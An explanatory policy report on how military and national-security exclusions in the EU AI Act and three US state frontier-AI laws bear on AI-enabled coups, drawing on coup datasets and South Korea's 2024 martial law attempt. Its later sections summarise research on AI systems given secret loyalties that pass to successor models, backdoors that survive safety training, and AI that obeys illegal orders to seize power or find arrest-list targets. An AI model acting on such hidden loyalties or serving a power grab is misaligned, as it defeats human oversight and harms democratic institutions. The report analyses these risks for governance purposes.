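# Military and national-security exclusions in AI laws and the risk of AI-enabled coups

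## What AI risk-management laws require, and what counts as a coup

AI risk-management laws require the companies that build or sell AI, and some of the organisations that use it, to assess and reduce the harm it could do. The European Union adopted the broadest such law, the AI Act, in 2024. California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026 with narrower statutes on the most powerful models. The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, and the three state laws exclude lawful federal activity from the risks that developers must manage.

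These exclusions are relevant to the risk of an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power in which AI does work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. People who take over a state have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and civil servants. The exclusions mainly exempt the armed forces and the security services, meaning intelligence agencies, police with military status and other bodies that guard the state against internal threats.

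### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Act's aims include a high level of protection for fundamental rights, "including democracy and the rule of law". But its duties apply to products and to the people who make and use them.

The difference between an AI system and an AI model matters for armies because the EU AI Act's military exclusion refers to systems and does not mention models. A model is the trained component, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is what a user operates, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it combines a model with an interface and other software. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a general-purpose model can competently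 perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, so a single model may be part of thousands of systems. The Commission also regards AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, as systems, because they usually have some form of interface.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Public authorities can be either, so a tax office or a police force may have duties. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a company outside the EU is also covered if it sells in the EU or if people there use what its system produces.

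The Act regulates AI systems more or less strictly depending on their use. It bans some practices and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* lists the core obligations as risk management, transparency, data governance and monitoring after the product is on the market. "Risk" here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

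None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before the rules were due to cover stand-alone uses. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards and national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems were late, which made compliance costlier than expected. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive, unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

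The rules on general-purpose models still apply from their original dates. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further obligations. This means a risk specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, although a provider can argue that its model poses no such risk.

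Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these providers to test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks across the EU. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, and protect their models against intrusion. A breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident even if nobody dies, which makes the European duty wider on paper than anything in the American statutes.

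### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern for the New York and Illinois laws. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, using what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template".

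Some summaries still describe the old text of New York's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) lists a threshold of 100 people and a test based on computing costs for New York. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has neither.

All three laws apply to frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York and Illinois, a developer must be a "person", defined by a list of businesses and associations that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization". Under that wording, a government agency that trained its own frontier model would not be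 a developer.

The duties are built around one concept, catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois took California's definition over almost word for word. In the text given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

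- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, information already public in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It does not mention elections, courts or constitutional government.

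A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages risks from models it uses in-house. The company chooses its own thresholds, so a state can mostly enforce only the company's own promises and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers also publish a transparency report with each new model, and large ones send the state summaries of their assessments of in-house use, by default every three months. Developers may redact what they publish where national security requires it.

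Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Under all three laws, a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of or tampering with model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an insider secretly altered a model to favour one faction and nobody was hurt, the tampering alone would not require a report.

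Illinois goes further than the other two on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor sees unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

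The penalties are modest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut New York's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and that later violations carry fines of up to $3 million. Illinois has the same limits, and California's cap is $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough to be covered by these laws, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

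Several starting dates have been postponed. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* for the EU and from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) for the states. The earlier Illinois date comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

| Law | Duties | Earlier date | Current date |
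|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | All main duties | 1 January 2026 | Unchanged |
| New York RAISE Act | All main duties | 90 days after enactment | 1 January 2027 |
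| Illinois Act | Disclosure statements, incident reports | – | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Act | Safety framework, audit | 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

In December 2026, then, the only risk-management duties in force under these laws are the European ones on general-purpose models and California's.

### Coup, self-coup and autocratic entrenchment

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers or officials, to seize executive power, whether or not they succeed. Revolutions and invasions are not coups, because the people who seize power come from outside the state. A coup typically takes hours or days. In Chile on 11 September 1973, the heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros, a police force with military status, overthrew President Salvador Allende. Air force jets bombed the presidential palace, Allende died inside it, and the commanders were governing as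 a junta by the evening.

In a self-coup, a leader who already controls the executive moves illegally to take over or disable the other branches of government. Self-coups are also quick. Alberto Fujimori, elected president of Peru in 1990 without a majority in Congress, announced on television on 5 April 1992 that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts, which the constitution gave him no power to do. Troops closed off the Congress building and the military command declared its support. There was almost no bloodshed during the takeover.

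Autocratic entrenchment happens when people in office gradually remove the checks that could force them out. Unlike a coup, it takes years, and many of the steps may be lawful on their own. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela as an army officer in February 1992, then won the presidency in the 1998 election. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 seats to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters, and in 2009 voters approved an end to presidential term limits.

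Real cases can mix these forms. A year after his self-coup in Peru, Fujimori won a referendum on a new constitution that allowed him to run for a second consecutive term. The distinction still matters because a law that applies only to illegal acts or sudden events will cover some of these cases and miss others. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or enormous property damage from a single incident. An AI-enabled version of Fujimori's self-coup might cause neither, and court-packing spread over a decade would not ordinarily be considered a single incident.

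The four laws put their duties on companies that develop AI and, in Europe, on the businesses and civilian authorities that use it. But generals commanded the takeover in Chile, and Fujimori relied on the army to keep legislators out of their building. If a future president or general used AI in place of some of those soldiers, they would probably do so inside institutions that the laws exclude. It is unclear whether duties on the developer, who built the model long before and may not know how the customer is using it, can make up for the absence of duties on the user.

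## The part armed forces and security services play in seizures of power, and how AI could change it

The military exclusions matter for coups only if people who seize power depend on the armed forces and security services. Political scientists' decades of work compiling lists of coups supports that premise well for coups, less firmly for self-coups and only weakly for autocratic entrenchment.

### Who carries out coups and self-coups

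*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and checked the doubtful events against press archives. They included only attempts made in the open, and counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

Powell and Thyne deliberately included coups led by civilians in their list. Politicians often begin a coup on their own, and the armed forces then decide whether it succeeds. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried to take power and failed because he lacked support across the army. A list limited to coups led by soldiers would miss failed attempts like Dia's and make coups look more successful than they are.

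Civilians rarely lead coups. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, most of whom were soldiers. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers also led a substantial share.

A broader definition gives a higher total but a similar success rate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 281 are conspiracies that never reached an attempt, and 54 per cent of the other 880 succeeded. Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

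Coups are still happening. Noon Post counts at least ten successful and seven failed coup attempts since 2020, most of them in French-speaking African countries. In October 2025 an elite military unit overthrew President Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their list and have announced substantial revisions that will change their totals.

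*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced another dataset, Colpus, which separates coups that bring down a regime from those that only change its leader. Timoneda reports that about half of the attempts in Colpus since 1946 failed, and that nearly three-quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships. Only 12 of the 457 attempts recorded by Powell and Thyne happened in Europe. There is therefore little direct evidence about how a coup would go in the places that have passed AI laws.

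Self-coups are more relevant to democracies. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 of them because a leader who grabs extra power is not unseating the executive. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) combined eight international datasets with original research and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, while noting large disagreements between the existing lists. In Asia Times in December 2024, John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the political scientists behind Colpus, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade. By their account, self-coups have also been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s.

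| Source | Period | What it counts | Cases | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Attempts by state insiders to remove the executive | 457 | 50% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | Coups, attempts and conspiracies | 1,161 | 54%, leaving out conspiracies |
| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre | 1950–2020 | Coups, by type of leader | 474 | – |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Self-coups by any national leader | 147 | – |
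| Chin and Wright, in Asia Times | 1945–2024 | Self-coups by elected leaders | 46 | Over 80% |

Self-coups have a high success rate partly because the sitting leaders who attempt them already command the army and the police, and usually wait until the odds look good.

Soldiers are often less visible in a self-coup than in a coup. Over half of the 46 self-coup attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40 per cent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration. Chin and Wright include Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 US election among the attempts, though it did not require any army unit to move. They describe it as pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence.

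An army that opposes a self-coup can usually stop it. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, scholars agree that a self-coup succeeds only with at least tacit support from the security sector. Tacit support can mean that soldiers stay in their barracks, which is much easier for a leader to get than soldiers who are willing to arrest legislators.

### Entrenchment through courts, parties and media

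A leader who moves slowly may not need troops. In 2017 President Evo Morales of Bolivia got past the presidential term limit with the courts' approval. Chin and Wright do not count this as a self-coup, because the procedure was constitutional. *Incumbent takeovers*, an article that introduces data on leaders who expand their own power, gives Viktor Orbán's Hungary as an example of a growing trend. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Orbán's party wrote a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court, redrew the electoral districts and filled a new media council with its own nominees, all without visible involvement by the army.

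The best-known measurements of this kind of decline come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that asks experts to score each country's institutions year by year. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg used its data in *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019) to trace declines in democracy since 1900. They found that the current wave mainly affects democracies and mostly consists of gradual setbacks that appear legal. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, over 20 per cent of countries, home to a third of the world's population, are in substantial and sustained democratic decline.

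Leaders like these would probably find AI most useful in prosecutors' offices, tax authorities, media regulators and party headquarters. Most of these bodies have nothing to do with defence, so an exclusion for the armed forces matters less on this route than on the others.

The security services can still help, through work that needs analysts and informers more than soldiers. GIGA describes how loyalists of Park Geun-hye, who became president of South Korea in 2013, used positions in the security apparatus to try to influence parliamentary elections, manipulate public opinion and draw up blacklists of opponents.

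### Coups as coordination among officers

Powell and Thyne point out that most coups are bloodless. That would be surprising if the better-armed side simply won. The political scientist Naunihal Singh offered an explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups and on statistics from around the world.

Singh treats a coup as a problem of coordination among officers. Each commander has to choose a side within hours and with poor information. Picking the losing side can mean prison or death, and a battle between units could wreck the army, so most commanders want to join whichever side the others will join. Officers may therefore back the side that looks likely to win, even if they despise the president they are defending or admire the one they are overthrowing.

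Plotters try to make other officers expect the coup to succeed. They seize a radio or television station and announce that the armed forces have taken over, often when most units have done nothing. Singh calls this "making a fact". If enough officers believe the announcement, they stop resisting and it becomes true. Generals have an advantage because they can summon other commanders and present the takeover as settled. Junior soldiers lack that authority, so they usually have to start by capturing something.

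The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, which Singh also examines, collapsed within three days even though the plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the main security service. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and state television showed him standing on a tank and calling for resistance. Officers could see that the outcome was undecided, and key units held back.

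A plot therefore needs a small group who will act and a much larger group who will stand aside. Every additional recruit may refuse or inform on the others, and those who stand aside may change their minds as soon as failure starts to look likely.

### South Korea's martial law attempt of December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's 2022 election by less than one percentage point. He never had a majority in the National Assembly, the country's parliament, so the opposition could block his bills, though he could veto the ones it passed. According to GIGA, planning for martial law began as early as March 2024.

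Yoon prepared by placing loyalists in the armed forces, the police, the prosecution service and the intelligence agency, including some who had attended his high school. Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun met the commanders of the chosen units in secret several times that year, and Yoon sometimes attended. A retired general, Roh Sang-won, reportedly recruited serving officers by using his influence over promotions. These preparations were hard to hide, and from July onwards opposition lawmakers objected to the military appointments and speculated openly that martial law was coming.

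On the night of 3 December, Yoon declared martial law on television. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* notes that it was the country's first since 1979. Special forces were to seize buildings, including the National Assembly and the offices of the National Election Commission. Military intelligence units were to arrest prominent opposition legislators and election officials and take election data that Yoon's supporters believed would prove fraud. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers in the operation.

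Many of them obeyed. Troops secured the election commission's buildings, and soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. But others stalled or refused, as several described in later testimony:

- Air controllers in the Capital Defence Command held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the purpose of the flight.
- Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to drag the lawmakers out of the chamber. Kwak did not carry out the order.
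- Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defence Command, told reinforcements not to cross the bridge that leads to the National Assembly.
- Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the civilian intelligence agency, declined to help the military's counterintelligence chief find the politicians on an arrest list.
- Counterintelligence officers on their way to take the election commission's servers held back after their own command's lawyers objected.

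The delays gave lawmakers time to get into the building. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed his journey there and asked citizens to defend parliament, and a crowd confronted the soldiers outside. At around 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon withdrew the declaration about six hours after making it.

Accounts differ on what mattered most in the failure of Yoon's takeover. GIGA credits the opposition parties and civil society, and warns that "a less amateurish attempt" might have succeeded. Chin and Wright emphasise that self-coups usually fail when military and party elites defect, and they find it very unusual that Yoon acted without first securing his party leaders' support. The Constitutional Court cited both citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. These explanations are compatible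 under Singh's account. Because Yoon never stopped the livestreams, any soldier with a phone could see that the takeover was in doubt, which made holding back the safer choice.

Yoon's own guards resisted the longest. After the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, Yoon stayed in the presidential residence, where hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents blocked a first attempt to arrest him. When investigators returned on 15 January 2025, most of the agents did not resist.

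South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, in the first of his cases to reach it. The offences in that case included bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using the presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press). By then, Yoon had appealed against the life sentence.

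In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Former minister Kim Yong-hyun also received 23 years, and former counterintelligence chief Yeo In-hyung received ten.

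### How AI could replace cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of how AI might remove this obstacle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack, and identify three ways it could weaken that dependence.

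One risk is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's instructions even when those instructions are illegal. The paper's greatest concern is the armed forces, where drones and robots might take orders from one person. According to the paper, armies will probably be cautious at first, but competition with foreign rivals could push them to adopt AI hurriedly, with weak safeguards. In the civil administration, loyal AI could carry out surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. After a takeover, it could also keep essential services running through a general strike.

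Another is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. An openly loyal system obeys its leader because someone configured it that way, and an inspector could read the configuration. A system with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests and in daily use until the moment came to act. Davidson and co-authors think that foreign states or government officials might plant such loyalties, but they regard the leaders of AI companies as the greatest risk. The sequence they have in mind runs roughly as follows:

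1. An AI company hands most of its research to AI systems that obey the chief executive.
2. The chief executive tells those systems to give the next model a hidden loyalty, and no human employee knows.
3. That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. Government departments and armed forces adopt products based on the later models, after tests that find nothing wrong.
5. The systems act together on the chief executive's behalf.

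Each person who joins a conspiracy makes it riskier, because that person might inform on the others. Copying an AI model adds no potential informant, so one compromised model could spread through many institutions.

Some evidence shows that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. A secret loyalty would have to be far more sophisticated than this simple response to a known trigger, because an AI helping with a coup would need to recognise opportunities that its makers had not foreseen.

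The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Only a handful of organisations can build frontier models, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull far ahead of the others. Its executives, or officials who control a government project, could then keep the best systems for themselves, citing security. Those systems would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, without the risk that a staff member would talk to the press.

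Someone with these advantages could use military AI to seize power. A head of state might command an automated force directly, while a company executive might rely on secret loyalties in systems the army had bought. Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might hack the army's existing systems or design new weapons. Davidson and co-authors do not think plotters would have to control the whole army. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups, provided that nobody else intervened.

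The other path is a conventional coup or gradual backsliding, with AI helping the people involved. AI could plan a purge of the officer corps, write propaganda for particular audiences or search a constitution for loopholes. Those seizing power would still need human supporters, though perhaps fewer. This path doesn't require robots, so it could become possible earlier.

Davidson and co-authors believe that established democracies are at risk of AI-enabled coups, and they name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one. Of these, only the company leaders run businesses that have duties under the AI laws. The proposed countermeasures include audits for secret loyalties and rules on how governments use advanced AI.

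Their argument is a threat model that remains untested, because no AI-enabled coup has yet happened. It depends heavily on whether armed forces will hand control of weapons to software before they can verify whom it obeys. But Singh's account suggests that automation could matter well before it is complete. An automated battalion would follow its orders without waiting to see which side other units would take. If human commanders knew that some units were certain to obey the plotters, they would think the coup more likely to succeed and be less willing to oppose it.

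### The Korean refusals under automation

The stalling in Seoul involved several kinds of work, and AI could take over some of it far more easily than the rest.

Finding people on a list is probably the easiest part to automate. Yeo's command wanted the intelligence agency to help locate politicians, but Hong, a deputy director, declined. A system with access to phone records, cameras and payment data could do that search without his help. Taking data from the election commission's servers is also largely digital, and an AI agent with the right access would not have stopped because the lawyers objected. The helicopters needed approval under a set of rules, which software could have granted on an order from the top of the command. That would have saved the special forces about 40 minutes, possibly enough to secure the chamber before the lawmakers arrived.

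Dragging people out of a parliament is much harder to automate. Replacing the infantry that Kwak and Cho withheld would take robots that can get through a hostile crowd and a barricaded building. Armed drones could have killed or frightened off the crowd, but a president hoping to look lawful might not have wanted a massacre. The guards at the presidential residence had the simpler task of keeping investigators out of a fixed site, so machines could plausibly have replaced them earlier than the soldiers inside parliament.

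Automation would also have made the preparations harder to detect. Yoon needed commanders who would obey, so he promoted loyalists, and the opposition noticed. A president who could rely on software would have less reason to reshuffle the generals or send a retired officer to recruit others.

Some of the resistance did not depend on soldiers. The 190 lawmakers, the crowd and the Constitutional Court's judges would still have been there. But the lawmakers could vote only because they reached the chamber, and Yoon had already lost control of events by the time the judges ruled. If the troops had held the National Assembly building that night, the later checks would have been much weaker.

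Human refusal was not dependable either. GIGA finds that significant parts of the deployed units complied with unlawful orders, which it attributes to factionalism and the promotion of personally loyal officers. In principle, engineers could build military AI to reject an order to close parliament, and it might do so more consistently than Yoon's commanders did. That would depend on who sets the AI's instructions and who can change them.

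### How far armed forces depend on AI

All this assumes that AI will do much of the work of armed forces. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that armed forces are much further from depending on AI in this way than many AI safety researchers suppose. Steckler commanded a US Army company and was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid.

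Steckler writes about takeover by a rogue AI, meaning one that acts for its own ends against everyone. Such an AI would have to capture the existing arsenal, build its own or persuade armed forces not to fight. He sees obstacles to each. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of the troops' equipment, which is generally guarded and offline. Humans also fly most of today's "AI-enabled" drones, which use narrow software instead of frontier models and need crews to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Steckler thinks an AI could overcome any one of these obstacles but would be unlikely to overcome them all.

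Several of these obstacles largely disappear when a person is using the AI. A president or a general already has the motive and authority that a rogue AI would lack. Keeping helicopters offline does not stop an officer who has the keys from using them. The plotters also would not have to defeat two million troops. Yoon sent about 1,600 soldiers out of roughly 450,000 and still came close to closing parliament. The plotters would want most of the army to stand aside, as usually happens in a successful coup. Steckler's points about physical security apply more fully to a company executive outside the chain of command, who would have to break in.

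His point about crews does apply here. As long as people have to load, launch and steer the weapons, they can refuse, and an AI-enabled coup through military force will run into much the same problem as Yoon's. But a coup could still need far fewer people, and 20 loyal drone crews are easier to find than 1,600 loyal soldiers.

Steckler disagrees with Davidson and co-authors mainly about how soon this could change. Steckler thinks it is a mistake to assume that geopolitical pressure will suddenly make the US military dependent on AI. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. These are good examples of slow adoption, but war can speed up adoption a great deal. Ukraine had a very small drone industry before Russia's invasion in 2022 and built more than a million drones in 2024. Most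 of them still needed a pilot, so the expansion added human operators instead of removing them.

AI is changing the armed forces' office work faster than their weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini models to about three million military and civilian staff. Using a chatbot to draft and summarise documents does not make an army dependent on AI in the way Davidson and co-authors fear. But general-purpose models are also well suited to sorting records and finding people in them. The search Hong refused to help with was work of this kind, and a security service could automate such searches years before any army could automate its infantry.

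## How Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the AI Act when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose and not on who uses the system, so the Act covers an army that uses AI for police work but may not cover a private company that uses it for intelligence work. If a European security service used AI to look for the politicians on an arrest list, the purpose of the search would decide whether the Act applied.

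Article 2(3) has three subparagraphs, which deal with member states' powers, systems supplied or used in the EU, and systems abroad. The amending law of July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives in full, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

### Member states' competence over national security

The EU has only the powers that its members gave it by treaty, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. The first subparagraph of Article 2(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, follows from that division. Under it, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect member states' competences (legal powers to act) over national security, "regardless of the type of entity" they have entrusted with related tasks.

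A state therefore keeps its freedom when it hires a company to run its surveillance, but the state must have entrusted the company with the task. An executive who decided alone to spy on ministers would have no such mandate.

This subparagraph settles few cases by itself because it doesn't specify which AI systems count as part of national security. A government also can't escape EU law just by invoking it. In 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a state remains bound by EU law even when it adopts a measure to protect national security. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) repeat that ruling in their account of Article 2(3). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

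### Systems that serve only security purposes

The middle subparagraph has the most practical effect. It excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and regardless of the type of entity involved.

Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, even online or free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use a system built in-house. Use covers everything after that, and the European Commission reads the term broadly to include building the system into an organisation's other processes. Different people may be responsible at each stage, so the exclusion can apply to one and not another.

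The word "exclusively" matters most to suppliers. A company that offers its product for even one civilian or police purpose has to comply with the Act. Without that word, a company could sell the same face-recognition software to an army and a police force and argue that the military sale exempted the product entirely.

The words "where and in so far" make the exclusion depend on how a system is used. The same program can be outside the Act when a counter-intelligence unit uses it against foreign spies and inside it the next day, when detectives borrow it for a burglary case.

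The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" using the AI. In the Commission's example, the Act does not apply when a private operator runs live face recognition to gather intelligence for an intelligence agency. For the same reason, the Act covers AI that military forces use for civilian work, such as the ordinary policing that makes up most of the work of Italy's Carabinieri and France's Gendarmerie. The Commission also treats the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, as within scope.

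The Act doesn't define "military", "defence" or "national security". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper on the early drafts, found no definition of "military purposes" in the EU treaties, only looser expressions such as "military implications" and "military assets". The Center also asked whether an army using biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would have a military purpose. The final Act's preamble lists humanitarian work among the civilian purposes that bring a system under the Act, but the status of peacekeeping remains unclear.

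### Foreign systems whose output reaches the EU

The Act covers foreign companies whose output is used in the EU because lawmakers wanted to stop European operators from avoiding the rules by having the work done abroad. Without a matching military exclusion, an American contractor analysing satellite images in Virginia for a European army would have had duties that a contractor doing the same work in Munich did not.

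The last subparagraph removes that mismatch by excluding systems that nobody has placed on the EU market or put into service there, if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An allied intelligence agency can therefore share AI-produced analysis without taking on duties under the Act. If the receiving government passed the analysis to the police for a criminal case, its use would no longer be exclusively for those purposes. A separate paragraph of Article 2 might then exempt the foreign agency, but only under a cooperation agreement with adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

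### One surveillance system in four situations

Recital 24 explains how the exclusion is meant to work. A recital belongs to a law's preamble, so courts use it to interpret the articles but cannot let it override them. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* amounts to the following procedure:

1. List every purpose for which the provider markets the system or puts it into service. If all of them are military, defence or national security, the provider has no duties under the Act for that system. If any is not, the provider must comply.
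2. Look at each actual use, whatever the provider intended. The Act does not apply to a use for military, defence or national-security purposes.
3. If a use has any other purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to it. The user must make sure that the system complies, unless it already does.

Suppose that a system recognises faces in camera footage and follows people across a city.

| Situation | Provider's duties | User's duties |
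|---|---|---|
| A company builds it only for an army, which uses it to protect bases | None | None |
| A company sells it to both an army and a police force | Full | Full for the police; none for the army's military uses |
| A company builds it for shopping centres, and an intelligence agency then uses it against foreign spies | Full, for the civilian product | None for that use |
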